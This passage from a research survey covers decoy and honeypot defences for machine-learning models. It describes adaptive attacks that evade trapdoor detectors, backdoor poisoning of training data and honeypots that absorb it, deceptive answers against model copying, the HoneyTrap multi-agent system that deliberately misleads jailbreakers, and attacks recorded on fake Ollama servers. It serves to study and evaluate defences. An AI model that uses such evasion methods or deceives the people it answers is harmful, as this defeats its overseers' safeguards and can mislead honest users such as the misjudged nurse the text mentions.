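Here F(x) is the model's answer for image x, y is the true label, Δ is the pattern and y_t is the protected label. The function ℓ measures how far an answer is from a label, and λ sets the weight of the trapdoor relative to ordinary accuracy. To protect every label, the defender gives each its own pattern and adds a term for each.

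Next, the defender runs many images containing the pattern through the trained model and records the activations, the numbers inside the model just before it turns them into probabilities. Their average is the trapdoor's signature, S. If g(x) stands for the activations that a new image produces, the detector flags the image when

cos(g(x), S) = g(x) · S / (|g(x)| |S|) > φ

This is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are in exactly the same proportions. The defender sets the threshold φ by measuring how similar normal images are to the signature and deciding what share of them may be flagged by mistake.

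Suppose there are only three activations, the signature is (1, 2, 2) and φ is 0.9. A normal image of a speed-limit sign produces (6, 2, 3). Its similarity to the signature is 16 / (7 × 3) = 0.76, so it passes. An adversarial image that has fallen into the trapdoor produces the same numbers in a different order, (2, 3, 6). Its similarity is 20 / (7 × 3) = 0.95, so the detector flags it.

### What the theorem proves

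Shan and colleagues prove two theorems about trapdoors. The first assumes that the pattern produces the protected label with probability at least 1 − μ on any input, and that the attacker's image produces almost the same activations as an image containing the pattern. Under those assumptions, the attack succeeds with probability at least 1 − μ.

The second theorem covers an attacker who uses different images from the defender's. If no event's probability differs by more than ρ between the two collections, the attack succeeds with a probability of at least 1 − (μ + ρ). For example, if μ is 0.03 and ρ is 0.05, the probability is at least 92%.

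The theorems show that the trapdoor is good bait, since an image that resembles it will almost certainly fool the model. They don't show that attacks will produce such images, because they assume the resemblance that the detector looks for. In the abstract, Shan and colleagues describe the result more strongly, as a proof that attacks will resemble the trapdoor. They acknowledge later in the paper that an attacker may not always follow the trapdoor, and they rely on experiments to show that existing attacks usually do.

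### Detection rates and false alarms

The tests covered six standard attacks on four tasks. FGSM takes a single step along the gradient, and PGD takes many small ones. CW and ElasticNet look for the smallest change that fools the model. BPDA approximates the gradient when a defence hides it, and SPSA tries random directions instead of computing the gradient. The table gives the share of adversarial examples detected when every label had a trapdoor and the detector wrongly flagged 5% of unaltered images.

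| Task | CW | ElasticNet | PGD | BPDA | SPSA | FGSM | Accuracy on honest images, without and with trapdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 96.8% | 98.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94.1% | 99.2%, 98.6% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 95.6% | 96.5% | 98.1% | 97.6% | 97.2% | 98.3% | 97.3%, 96.3% |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 94.0% | 94.0% | 100% | 99.4% | 100% | 97.3% | 87.3%, 86.9% |
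| Faces (YouTube Face) | 98.7% | 98.2% | 100% | 97.5% | 96.3% | 94.8% | 99.4%, 98.8% |

The trapdoors reduced accuracy by at most about one percentage point and increased training time by up to half. False alarms are a bigger problem. In the earlier example of 1,000,000 requests a day, 10 of them malicious, a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 50,000 false alerts, and only about one alert in 5,000 would be real. Lowering the rate to 2% would still leave 20,000 false alerts, and in the worst case detection fell to 88.3%.

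An attacker might try to avoid the trapdoor by developing the attack on a different model. Shan and colleagues tested this by removing the trapdoor from a copy of the protected model and attacking the copy. On traffic signs, the detector caught only 7% of the resulting images, but across the tasks at most 6.7% of such images fooled the protected model, so the missed detections hardly mattered. They also trained a substitute model on the protected model's answers. The substitute also learned the trapdoor, and the detector caught more than 95% of the attacks developed on it.

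### Attacks that take the trapdoor into account

The six standard attacks did not account for any defence. An attacker who expects a trapdoor can search for an input that both fools the model and produces activations unlike the signature. In the small example, the attacker would look for an image that the model still labels "speed limit" but whose similarity to the signature is below 0.9.

*A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (Carlini, 2020) describes an attack on the basic version of Shan and colleagues' honeypot defence. Detection fell to 0%, even with the detector set to flag 10% of clean images, and the changes to the images stayed within the original limit. The attack also lowered the AUC, which is the probability that the detector rates a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Shan and colleagues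 had reported at least 0.97 against earlier attacks, but Carlini reduced it to 0.02, so the detector nearly always rated adversarial images as less suspicious than clean ones. Carlini completed the work within two and a half hours of first looking at the code.

Keeping the signature secret did not prevent the attack. Ordinary attacks fall into the trapdoor, so an attacker can run several of them and average the resulting activations to estimate the signature. This estimate improves the more reliably the trapdoor catches attacks.

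Shan and colleagues worked with Carlini and added two countermeasures before their paper's final publication. The detector compared only a random selection of activations, which the defender could keep changing, and each label could have several trapdoors. On handwritten digits, an attacker who knew the signature succeeded nearly 90% of the time against the basic version, but only 40% of the time when the detector used a random 5% of the activations. Adding more trapdoors to each label made only a slight difference. With both countermeasures, an attacker who had to estimate the signature succeeded less than 40% of the time.

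A 40% success rate is still high for an attacker who can try again. Five independent attempts would have a 92% chance of at least one success, although the failures would probably alert the defender. Shan and colleagues called these results preliminary and said the defence needed much more work.

A stronger attack followed within a year. In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) developed a search that alternates between fooling the classifier and avoiding the detector, with each step designed to preserve progress on the other aim. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded every time when the detector was set to flag 5% of unaltered images, compared with the 2% attack success rate first reported for the defence. It still succeeded more than 90% of the time when the detector flagged half of all unaltered images,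 a rate that would make the model useless. Shan's team confirmed that the attack images evaded their detector. Bryniarski and colleagues describe the random selection of activations as part of the defence, but they don't report separately how much it helped.

These attackers had the model's weights, and in Bryniarski and colleagues' test they also had the detector. A customer of the imaginary company would see only the filter's answers and would find the same attack harder. The tests with substitute models don't show how much harder, because those attackers weren't trying to avoid the trapdoor. A defence that depends on keeping the weights secret would fail once someone stole them.

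The episode also shows why a defender's own tests may not be enough. Carlini's first attempt used a formula that Shan and colleagues had already tried without success, yet it lowered the AUC to 0.46, worse than guessing. Carlini could not explain why the results differed. An adaptive attack may therefore fail because it was run poorly rather than because the defence is strong. Bryniarski and colleagues also warn against using their method as a standard test, because an attack has to suit the particular defence.

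### What became of trapdoors

The same cycle took place with text classifiers. An attacker can look for a universal trigger, a few words that push almost any text towards a chosen label. *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY* (2020) describes a defence, DARCY, that trains trapdoor words into the model to catch such triggers. An adaptive attacker reduced detection to nearly zero when each label had one trapdoor, but with ten or more, DARCY detected over 98% of attacks.

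Peng, He and colleagues (2024) later got past DARCY in *Bypassing DARCY Defense* by searching for triggers that fool the classifier but that DARCY's detector classes as normal text. In one example, adding the words "seek leak zone" to a positive text makes the classifier label it negative. On film reviews classified by a convolutional network, a fairly simple type of model, DARCY detected 99.5% of ordinary triggers but only 1.7% of the new ones. With the language model BERT, it detected 49.8% of the new triggers but also flagged 30.5% of reviews that contained no trigger.

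*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) still repeats the original detection results for trapdoors but omits the attacks that defeated them. Researchers have also applied the idea to a different threat, the copying of models. *Let Them Steal* (2026) lists several defences that plant traps to expose copied models, and proposes one that misdirects the copier during the copying. None of these later works reports a repaired trapdoor that withstood an attack like the one by Bryniarski and colleagues.

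### Two other honeypot designs for models

*HoneyModels* (Abdou, Sheatsley and colleagues, 2022) uses a secret key to choose which pixels carry a pattern. It adds the pattern to some training images and gives those images wrong labels, so that attacks will tend to reproduce the pattern. Its detector looks for the pattern in the submitted image, not in the model's activations.

The paper's headline claim is that its method reveals 69.5% of adversaries, but in its results table 69.5% is the detector's overall accuracy on handwritten digits, which also counts legitimate images it correctly let through. The detector caught 54.0% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 14.1% of legitimate images. On CIFAR-10 it caught 50.5% of attacks and wrongly flagged 37.8% of legitimate images, which isn't much better than guessing.

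Abdou and colleagues also claim to have tested adaptive adversaries, but they report only three standard attacks, by attackers who don't know whether the model contains a trap. The settings were also mild, with two of the attacks limited to five steps, while Carlini used 100.

An earlier design puts the traps around the model instead of inside it. Younis (2018), in *Using honeypots in a decentralized framework to defend against adversarial machine-learning attacks*, proposed surrounding an online prediction service with a network of high-interaction honeypots. Honeytokens would lead attackers to a decoy model, which would teach them the wrong labels and waste their computing time. The design is suited to defending against attackers who can only send queries and have to build a substitute model from the answers. The thesis's abstract reports no test results, against adaptive attacks or any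 others, so the design is best read as a proposal.

### Compared with adversarial training and certified robustness

Adversarial training is a common way to harden a model against these attacks. The defender repeatedly attacks the model during training and teaches it the correct labels for the resulting adversarial examples. This makes known attacks less effective, but Shan and colleagues note that attackers can overcome it with new attacks or different settings. Running a ten-step attack on every training image also makes training take roughly eleven times as much computation. The finished model is usually somewhat less accurate on ordinary images.

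Certified robustness provides a proof that no change up to a stated size will alter the model's answer for a given input. One method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the model's most common answer. If one label wins by a large enough margin, a small change to the original image can't overturn the result, except for a small statistical risk of error that the defender chooses. The proof covers any attack within the size limit, including attacks not yet invented. It doesn't cover larger changes, such as the patterned glasses that Abdou and colleagues mention as a way to fool face recognition, and it doesn't guarantee that the original answer was right.

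| | Adversarial training | Certified robustness | Trapdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it guarantees | Nothing formally, though known attacks succeed less often | No change within the stated size alters the answer | Nothing about attacks that avoid the trapdoor |
| What happens when the attacker knows the method | A new or stronger attack may work | The guarantee still holds | The attacker can search for images unlike the signature |
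| Main cost | Much longer training and usually some accuracy | Heavy computation, and difficulty with large models | Up to half as much training again, and many false alarms |
| Whether it reveals an attack | No | No | Yes, if the attack falls into the trapdoor |

As the second row shows, a trapdoor works only if the attacker searches in the way the defender expected, unlike a certificate, which holds however the attacker searches. This is why trapdoors did so badly against adaptive attacks.

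Shan and colleagues compared trapdoors with three other detectors and found that trapdoors performed better on average on all four tasks. They didn't compare trapdoors with either form of hardening, so their results can't show whether a trapdoor would add anything to a hardened model. Trapdoors and hardening might even conflict, since adversarial training removes easy routes to a wrong label and a trapdoor adds one.

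### Is a honeypot that absorbs backdoors deception?

Some researchers use the word "honeypot" for a defence against poisoned training data. An attacker might add a meaningless word, such as "bb", to 5% of the film reviews in a training set and label them all positive. A model trained on this set learns a backdoor, which makes it classify any review containing "bb" as positive while it handles other reviews normally.

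In *Setting the Trap*, Tang, Yuan and colleagues (2023) found that a language model's lower layers, which deal with words and phrases more than overall meaning, contain enough information to recognise such a trigger but not enough to judge a review. They therefore attached a small classifier to a lower layer as a honeypot, which quickly learns the trigger but learns little about the real task.

During training, the method divides the honeypot's loss on each example by the main model's recent average loss. If the ratio is below 0.1, the method does not train the main model on that example. For instance, if the main model's average loss is 1.0, the method would skip a poisoned review with a honeypot loss of 0.05 but train the main model on a clean review with a honeypot loss of 0.6. The defender discards the honeypot after training.

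Without a defence, all four types of backdoor tested on film reviews worked every time. With the honeypot, the success rate fell to about 7% for an added word, 8% for an added sentence, 21% for a change of writing style and 23% for a change of sentence structure. Accuracy on clean reviews fell by 0.8 to 2 percentage points. The threshold needs to be set carefully, because raising it from 0.1 to 0.4 made the main model ignore too many clean reviews, and accuracy dropped to 83.5%.

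Tang and colleagues also tested adaptive attacks that made the trigger harder for the honeypot to learn. The attacker could poison fewer examples, leave half of the poisoned examples with correct labels, or show only part of the trigger during training. Combining all three raised the attack's success rate to 24.9%, compared with 91.2% without a defence. The honeypot did better than trapdoors, but an attacker who poisons data has a harder task, because they have to prepare the attack before training starts and can't use the finished model's gradients.

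Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, adapted the idea to image models trained from scratch, where poisoned and clean examples are harder to separate. They add a short side branch that runs from the input directly to the final classifier. The branch learns simple triggers before the main network does, and extra terms in the training loss push the two to learn different things. The defender then removes the branch, and with it most of what the model learned about the trigger.

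Despite their name, these modules are a form of hardening. They act on training, which the defender runs after the attacker has finished poisoning the data. The attacker may later try the trigger, wrongly believing that the backdoor is there, but the defence gains nothing from that mistake. A trapdoor defence, by contrast, depends on the attacker submitting an image without realising that it carries the signature.

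A defender could use the absorbed backdoor to deceive the attacker by keeping the honeypot module and running it alongside the clean model. If the module gave the attacker's label with high confidence while the clean model gave a different one, that would suggest someone was trying the trigger. The defender could then investigate the account that sent the input while the attacker still believed the backdoor was undiscovered.

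## Tests of false answers against model copying and jailbreaks

An attacker can tell from a refusal that a jailbreak attempt has failed. They can then reword the prompt until the model stops refusing, and can automate this with a program that searches each reply for phrases like "Sorry, I can't help". A plausible false answer removes that signal. Suppose one prompt in 20 gets past the model's safety training. If the model refuses the other 19, the attacker keeps the one real answer. If it gives false answers instead, and the attacker can't tell them from the real one, any answer they pick has a 95% chance of being false.

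How much false answers help depends on how easily the attacker can check them. Running a piece of code takes seconds, while testing a laboratory procedure may take weeks.

With model extraction, false answers go into the copy's training data, and the copier may not notice until the copy performs badly.

### Spoiling the copy of a classifier

An attacker can copy an image classifier using pictures of things it was not built to classify. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, give the example of copying a model that identifies dog breeds by sending it photographs of cats. The classifier returns a probability for every breed, and the attacker trains the copy on all of these probabilities.

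Early defences altered the probabilities a model returns for each label. In *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations* (2018), Lee, Edwards and colleagues added misleading noise but kept the most likely label the same. They reported that this made the copy at least 20% less accurate or forced the attacker to send up to 64 times as many queries. However, an attacker can ignore the probabilities and train on the top label alone. When Kariyappa and Qureshi tried this, the noise protected the model only slightly better than no defence.

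Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2020), in *Prediction Poisoning*, accepted some wrong top labels in return for more protection. Their method mixes the true probabilities with a second set, chosen so that training on the result moves the copy's weights in a direction as far as possible from the correct one. They reported multiplying the copier's error rate by up to 85 with minimal effect on honest users. An error rate cannot exceed 100%, so a factor of 85 is possible only if the copy was originally wrong less than 1.2% of the time. The method also alters every customer's answers. When Kariyappa and Qureshi increased the alteration until the service's accuracy fell to zero, copies of two of the models were still about 50% accurate, because the altered answers still resembled the true ones. *D-ADD* (2025) similarly concludes that altering every answer gives minimal protection, especially against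 copiers who use only labels.

Kariyappa and Qureshi's own method, adaptive misinformation, gives false answers only to unusual queries. It identifies them by the model's confidence, which tends to be lower for images unlike those in its training data. The reply to an image x is

y′ = (1 − α) f(x) + α f̂(x), where α = 1 / (1 + e^(ν(y_max − τ)))

Here f(x) is the true set of probabilities, and f̂(x) comes from a second model trained to give wrong answers. The highest probability in f(x) is y_max, and the defence treats a query as suspicious when y_max is below the threshold τ. The number ν sets how sharply the reply switches from true to false, and Kariyappa and Qureshi set it to 1,000.

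Suppose the classifier distinguishes three breeds (labrador, poodle and beagle) and τ is 0.7. A customer's clear photograph of a labrador gets a top probability of 0.95, so α is practically 0 and the customer receives the true answer. A copier's photograph of a cat gets 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so α is practically 1 and the copier receives the second model's answer, say 0.05, 0.15 and 0.8. The copy learns to label the image a beagle, although the real model gave labrador the highest probability.

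Only an image whose top probability is very close to the threshold gets a mixture. If the true probabilities were 0.699, 0.201 and 0.1, α would be 0.73 and the reply would be about 0.22, 0.16 and 0.61. Once the top probability is more than 0.005 from the threshold, α is within 0.01 of 0 or 1, so in practice the formula works as a switch.

In one test, an attacker sent 50,000 queries to copy a classifier of 17 kinds of flower. When each defence left the service about 91% accurate, the copy was 14.3% accurate with adaptive misinformation and 63.6% accurate with prediction poisoning. The undefended classifier was 98.2% accurate, so honest customers got about seven more wrong answers in every 100 with either defence. The paper's abstract reports a much smaller loss of accuracy for the service, under 0.5%, for a reduction of up to 40% in the copy's accuracy.

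Raising the threshold misleads more copiers but also more honest customers. Customers with unusual pictures, such as a blurred photograph or one of a rare crossbreed, are most at risk. They receive a false answer when an honest "not sure" would be useful.

The defence also relies on copiers sending strange queries, so a copier with a good collection of dog photographs would mostly get true answers. *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* (2022) adds that attackers can defeat the defence by adapting the queries they generate.

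### Protecting a classifier without spotting the copier

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *MISLEADER*, argue that unusual queries are no longer a reliable sign of copying, because large models train on such varied public data that a copier may have similar data too. Their defence treats every query alike. It replaces the original model, f, with a substitute, d, that trains against a simulated copier, s. The substitute's training minimises

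L(f(x), d(x)) − λ L(s(x̃), d(x̃))

L measures how much two models' answers differ, x is an ordinary training image, and x̃ is a training image after cropping, flipping or recolouring. The first term trains the substitute to match the original's answers on ordinary images. The second trains it to be hard to imitate on the altered ones, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The finished service averages the answers of three substitutes with different internal designs.

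Cheng and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 and the harder CIFAR-100, which has 100 kinds of object. The table shows the accuracy of copies that used ResNet18, a standard design.

| Images | What the copier uses | Copy's accuracy, no defence | Copy's accuracy, with MISLEADER |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | All probabilities | 87.4% | 40.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Top label only | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | All probabilities | 58.7% | 15.3% |
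| CIFAR-100 | Top label only | 72.6% | 55.8% |

The label-only results matter more, because a copier who receives probabilities can ignore them and use only the labels. The label-only attack also used fewer queries on CIFAR-10, 8 million instead of 20 million. A sensible copier would therefore choose that attack, and the copy would lose about 14 percentage points rather than 47.

Cheng and colleagues report that the service's accuracy for honest users rose slightly, from 94.9% to 95.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 76.7% to 78.2% on CIFAR-100, probably because the service averages three models. Accuracy measures only whether the top label is correct, but a hospital that sends uncertain scans to a doctor also needs the probabilities to be trustworthy.

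### Copying a language model

A language model usually returns only text, so a defender who wants to mislead someone copying the model has to change that text. Any change may also affect honest users, and a defence can look strong simply because it makes everyone's answers worse. *Model Privacy* (2025) therefore proposes comparing defences only at the same loss to honest users, much as statisticians compare tests at the same false-positive rate.

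*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) measured both sides. The protected model was Qwen3-14B, and the copier trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the protected model's answers to 10,000 questions. Jiang tested three kinds of defence, in nine settings overall: paraphrasing the answers, replacing some with plausible wrong ones, and withholding information. Only the wrong answers are deceptive. The table gives the undefended result and six of the nine settings.

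| Change to the answers | Copy's maths score | Copy's coding score | Copy's conversation score, out of 10 | Average loss for honest users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | None |
| 5% wrong | 66.6% | 91.5% | 7.84 | 1.7% |
| 15% wrong | 65.6% | 89.0% | 7.75 | 5.2% |
| 30% wrong | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 9.8% |
| Heavy paraphrasing | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 7.0% |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 31.1% |
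| Length limit of 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 4.6% |

The wrong answers hurt honest users more than the copier. With 30% of answers wrong, the service's maths score fell from 78.4% to about 60%, while the copy's fell by only 1.2 percentage points. The copier was also naive, asking each question once and training on every answer. A copier who checked the maths and ran the code could have discarded many of the wrong answers.

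Giving wrong answers only to suspected copiers would spare most honest customers. But a 30% rate of wrong answers had little effect on the copier in this experiment, so the company would probably have to falsify a much larger share of its answers to suspected copiers, and Jiang did not test higher rates.

Removing the reasoning was the only change that seriously harmed the copy, and it did so only in maths. This result is hard to interpret because the same change cut the service's own maths score from 78.4% to 12.6%, although deleting the reasoning from a finished reply should leave the final answer intact. If the procedure often removed the answer too, the copy was trained on damaged examples, and the experiment is weak evidence about the effect of hiding reasoning alone.

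Jiang's results table also gives no score for the smaller model before it was trained on the answers. That model was already capable, so if the training improved it only slightly, any defence had little improvement to prevent.

Jiang writes that companies have explored countermeasures ranging from paraphrasing to deliberate poisoning, but cites no company statement confirming this. The claim is therefore weak evidence that any developer gives suspected copiers false answers.

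### The same defence against different copiers

*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) is a broader benchmark that covers six ways of copying a language model and ten defences. Three of the defences try to make the model's answers poor training material. ADS steers the model's choice of words, DOGe retrains the model's final layer, and Trace Rewriting rewrites each answer before the customer sees it.

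Liu and colleagues tested these three defences against three copying methods, each limited to 1,000 questions. SeqKD trains the copy directly on the protected model's answers, and QEDKS also generates its own follow-up questions. SODA trains the copy to prefer the protected model's answers to its own. The protected model had 72 billion parameters and the copy had 7 billion. The table shows the copy's average accuracy on six standard tests.

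| Copying method | No defence | ADS | DOGe | Trace Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 57.6% | 56.8% | 56.6% | 57.3% |
| QEDKS | 63.3% | 59.8% | 63.8% | 62.6% |
| SODA | 57.7% | 58.3% | 57.5% | 57.1% |

The largest fall in a copy's accuracy was 3.5 percentage points, for ADS against QEDKS. Two copies became slightly more accurate with a defence in place. Most of the changes are under one point and may be noise. Liu and colleagues didn't measure how the altered answers affected honest users, so we can't tell from their results whether even the 3.5-point fall would be worthwhile.

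These small effects may partly reflect how little the copies learned from the answers. In a separate experiment without defences, a SeqKD copy scored 60.7% after 100 questions and 60.5% after 10,000. Since the additional answers did not improve its score, most of the copy's accuracy probably came from its earlier training. Standard tests may therefore be a poor measure of the harm from copying. A company would care more about abilities that the smaller model lacked beforehand, and a defence might protect those better or worse than this benchmark suggests.

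### Rate limits, query detectors and watermarks

Companies can also resist copying without deception, for example with a rate limit, which caps the number of questions a customer may ask. The limit would have to be very strict to stop the copiers in the October benchmark, who needed only 1,000 questions, and a copier can spread the questions over several accounts.

A query detector looks for patterns in a customer's questions, and a company could also use it to decide whom to mislead. Liu and colleagues tested three detectors on batches of 50 questions. Two, MMD and SEAT, caught all 20 batches from QEDKS, which automatically generates distinctive follow-up questions. Against SeqKD, which uses ordinary-looking questions, MMD caught none and SEAT caught one. Neither raised a false alarm, but the researchers checked only four batches of honest questions, far too few to estimate the false-alarm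 rate for a service with a million requests a day. At present, a company could therefore direct false answers at copiers who send distinctive questions, but it would miss most of those who send ordinary-looking ones.

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in the wording of a model's answers. The company hopes that a copy trained on those answers will inherit the pattern, so that the company can later identify the copy as derived from its model. The watermark doesn't make the copy worse. It conceals something from the customer without misrepresenting anything, so by the test that Yuill and colleagues applied to closed curtains, it is denial rather than deception.

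The watermarks in the benchmark were unreliable. One of the three, ADFP, left no detectable trace in copies made with SeqKD or SODA. Another, Radioactivity, seemed to give very strong evidence of copying by QEDKS, with a p-value of about 0.00000003. But it gave almost the same value for a copy trained on answers without the watermark, so something other than the watermark was producing the result. A company that relied on this test could falsely accuse a competitor of copying.

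A tenth defence, DuFFin, compares a suspect model's answers with the original's and needs no watermark. As a control, Liu and colleagues used another model from the same developer that was not a copy. DuFFin rated it as more likely to be a copy than any of the three actual copies.

### How HoneyTrap prolongs a jailbreak

Decoy answers to jailbreaks have a different purpose from false answers to model copiers, because a jailbreaker usually wants one particular piece of forbidden information. In *HoneyTrap*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) designed a defence against jailbreaks that unfold over several messages. The attacker begins with harmless questions and moves gradually towards the forbidden one, so that no single step looks alarming.

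The system uses four AI agents, each a language model with written instructions for its role. The Threat Interceptor assesses each message in light of the conversation so far. If the message seems harmless, the system answers it normally. Otherwise, the Interceptor pauses, as if thinking, and gives a vague reply.

As the attacker's aim becomes clearer, the Misdirection Controller produces more elaborate decoys. It is instructed to make the attacker believe that the jailbreak is about to succeed. It writes long, technical-sounding replies that contain nothing usable, and keeps a history of its earlier deceptions so that each new reply is consistent with the last. The Forensic Tracker records the conversation and labels the attacker's methods. The System Harmonizer reviews the other agents' output and adjusts how strongly the system deceives.

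In one example conversation, the system estimated the probability of malicious intent at 9% after the first message, 34% after the second and 55% after the third. The deception therefore increases gradually, which may make it less obvious than a sudden change from helpful answers to refusals.

The agents take between 1.2 and 1.5 seconds to produce each reply, and Li and colleagues present this delay as a deliberate burden on the attacker. Ten messages would take at most 15 seconds, which would hardly trouble a person, let alone a program. To burden attackers, the defence therefore has to make them waste effort on false leads.

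### Did the decoys mislead anyone?

Li and colleagues tested HoneyTrap on 100 prepared attack conversations, each 3 to 10 messages long, using seven methods of persuasion. They ran the conversations on four models that are now old, and compared HoneyTrap with four defences that add safety instructions to the prompt. AI judges scored every reply from 1 (harmless) to 5 (highly harmful), and an attack counted as successful if any reply scored 4 or more. The paper's averages don't quite match its breakdown by method, so this table uses the breakdown to count successful attacks.

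| Protected model | Successful attacks with HoneyTrap, out of 100 | With the best of the four other defences |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 6 | 9 |
| GPT-4 | 6 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 23 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10 | 25 |

HoneyTrap did clearly better on Gemini and probably on Llama. The gaps of two and three conversations on the GPT models could easily be due to chance. The results also depended on the judge. In a check with human judges, 6% of attacks succeeded against HoneyTrap and 5% against Self-Reminder, which tells the model to behave responsibly. With a different AI judge, the figures were 7% and 2%. Li and colleagues nevertheless say that HoneyTrap had the lowest attack success rate with every judge.

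None of these comparisons isolates the effect of deception. HoneyTrap detects an attack and then misleads the attacker, but the researchers didn't test a version that detected attacks the same way and then refused. The experiment with shadow copies also lacked this comparison. A refusal would presumably prevent harmful output at least as well as a decoy, so the case for decoys depends on what the attacker does next.

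The HoneyTrap paper's main measure of deception, the "mislead success rate", is the share of conversations in which at least one reply scored exactly 2 for harmfulness, on the assumption that such a reply is misleading. HoneyTrap's rate was between 53% and 67%, about twice that of the best competing defence on each model. HoneyTrap therefore often produced replies of the intended kind, but the attacks came from a prepared set of conversations, so the rate can't show that an attacker believed the replies, gave up or wasted time. A better test would let an attacker decide after each reply whether to continue, and record how often a decoy made them stop.

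The evidence on computational burden is no clearer. Li and colleagues measure the burden on the attacker by the number of tokens, or pieces of words, that a conversation uses. On GPT-3.5-turbo they report an advantage of 39 to 62% over the other defences. Yet they claim an improvement of 149% in the abstract, and say elsewhere that attackers have to use 19.8 times as much computation. Long replies also burden the defender, who has to run four agents to produce them.

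Li and colleagues also tested what they call adaptive attacks, which put the whole attempt into a single carefully written prompt. Between 2% and 17% succeeded, depending on the model and method. The attackers didn't know about HoneyTrap, so these attacks weren't adaptive in the same sense as those that defeated trapdoors.

### When an ordinary user gets a decoy

Li and colleagues also ran HoneyTrap on 100 harmless conversations, covering tasks such as writing, maths and coding. Average helpfulness scores ranged from 7.1 to 8.4, depending on the model. They conclude that the defence doesn't make ordinary answers worse, but they don't give scores for the same models without it or say how many of these conversations triggered a decoy.

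The harmless conversations were an easy test, because requests such as help with algebra rarely look like attacks. The users most at risk of being mistaken for attackers are those with a good reason to ask about something dangerous, such as a nurse who wants to know how much of a drug is fatal or a security engineer studying malware. If the system refused, they would at least know to look elsewhere. But HoneyTrap is instructed to keep a suspected attacker believing that useful help is coming, so a misjudged nurse might keep asking, or act on an answer written to be useless.

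## Decoys in real use: honeypots for AI services and field trials

Unlike a laboratory study, a field deployment exposes a decoy to attackers the researchers did not choose, whether on the open internet or in a working office. It can therefore show who attacks, what they want and how much work the decoy creates for its owner. It seldom shows whether the decoy protected anything, because nobody knows what the same attackers would have done without it.

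### A fake AI server with no model behind it

Ollama is free software for running language models on one's own computer. By default it doesn't ask for a password, so anyone who can reach an Ollama server over the internet can use its models or delete them. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) describes a honeypot called Ollure that imitates such a server. It returns replies in the right format but contains no language model, so it costs little to run and gives an intruder little to take over.

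The researchers built two versions. The simpler one gives the same reply to every prompt. The fuller one remembers each visitor, so a model that the visitor "downloads" appears in the list of models afterwards. It can also repeat a phrase on request and do simple sums. Both versions would have answered faster than a real server, so the researchers timed a real one and added delays to match. A visitor who tells Ollure to download a model with 8 billion parameters waits 512 seconds.

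They put one copy of each version on a commercial cloud service in Frankfurt and another copy of each on a university network. Over 84 days, from 29 June to 20 September 2026, the four copies received 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses.

| What the visitor wanted | Requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| To know which models or software version the server has | 230,841 | 79.4% |
| To use a model | 56,063 | 19.3% |
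| To download, create, upload or delete a model | 3,983 | 1.4% |

More than half of the requests to use a model were arithmetic problems, such as 7 times 8, which visitors probably sent to check that a real model was there. Only 19 prompts asked for something harmful, such as a recipe for methamphetamine. However, visitors tried 501 times to download "abliterated" models, which are altered so that they no longer refuse requests.

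A smaller number of visitors attacked the server itself. In 55 requests, the visitor entered a file path in place of a model's name, sometimes the path to a private key or a cloud password. Others hid code for mining cryptocurrency in a new model's settings. In 27 requests, the visitor tried to change a model's instructions so it would ask its users for Bitcoin. Someone also tried to create a chatbot called Drakonchik that would recruit students to a supposed AI research consortium.

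The fuller version attracted about as many addresses as the simpler one (1,859 compared with 1,799), and the typical address sent it three requests instead of two. The extra realism therefore made little difference to most visitors, presumably because they were scanning programs that follow a script whatever the reply.

### What the counts mean

Elzer and colleagues also describe HIVE-AI, a honeypot that imitates five kinds of AI service, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic. It received 16,682 requests from 1,229 addresses in 20 days at a single site. Its designers mainly wanted to analyse the logs with a language model, which must not follow any instructions that attackers hide in their requests.

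HIVE-AI received about 834 requests a day, and Ollure averaged 866 per copy. The similarity is probably a coincidence, because Ollure's four copies ranged from 244 to 1,859 requests a day. One address sent 63,690 requests to a single copy, more than a fifth of all the traffic. Request counts mostly reflect how persistent a few programs are. Counting addresses is somewhat better, although one operator can use many of them.

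The counts do show that people are looking for AI services to exploit, even on servers that don't appear to run one. The SANS Internet Storm Center reported that an ordinary honeypot received 52 requests mentioning AI products such as Claude or OpenAI between 10 March and 13 April 2026.

Research projects and search engines scan the whole internet, so not everyone who touches a public decoy is an attacker. Elzer and colleagues therefore don't treat all the traffic they recorded as malicious. A company that investigated every request to Ollure, as it would for a honeypot on its internal network, would have had nearly 3,500 alerts a day.

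The two studies also don't show that decoys protect real services. Shodan, a search engine for devices connected to the internet, lists nearly 20,000 exposed Ollama servers. If attackers found the four decoys as attractive as the real servers, the dilution formula implies that the decoys would draw about 0.02% of attacks. A company could draw a much larger share by putting decoys beside its own servers, but neither study tested this.

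### An attack tool that runs on other people's models

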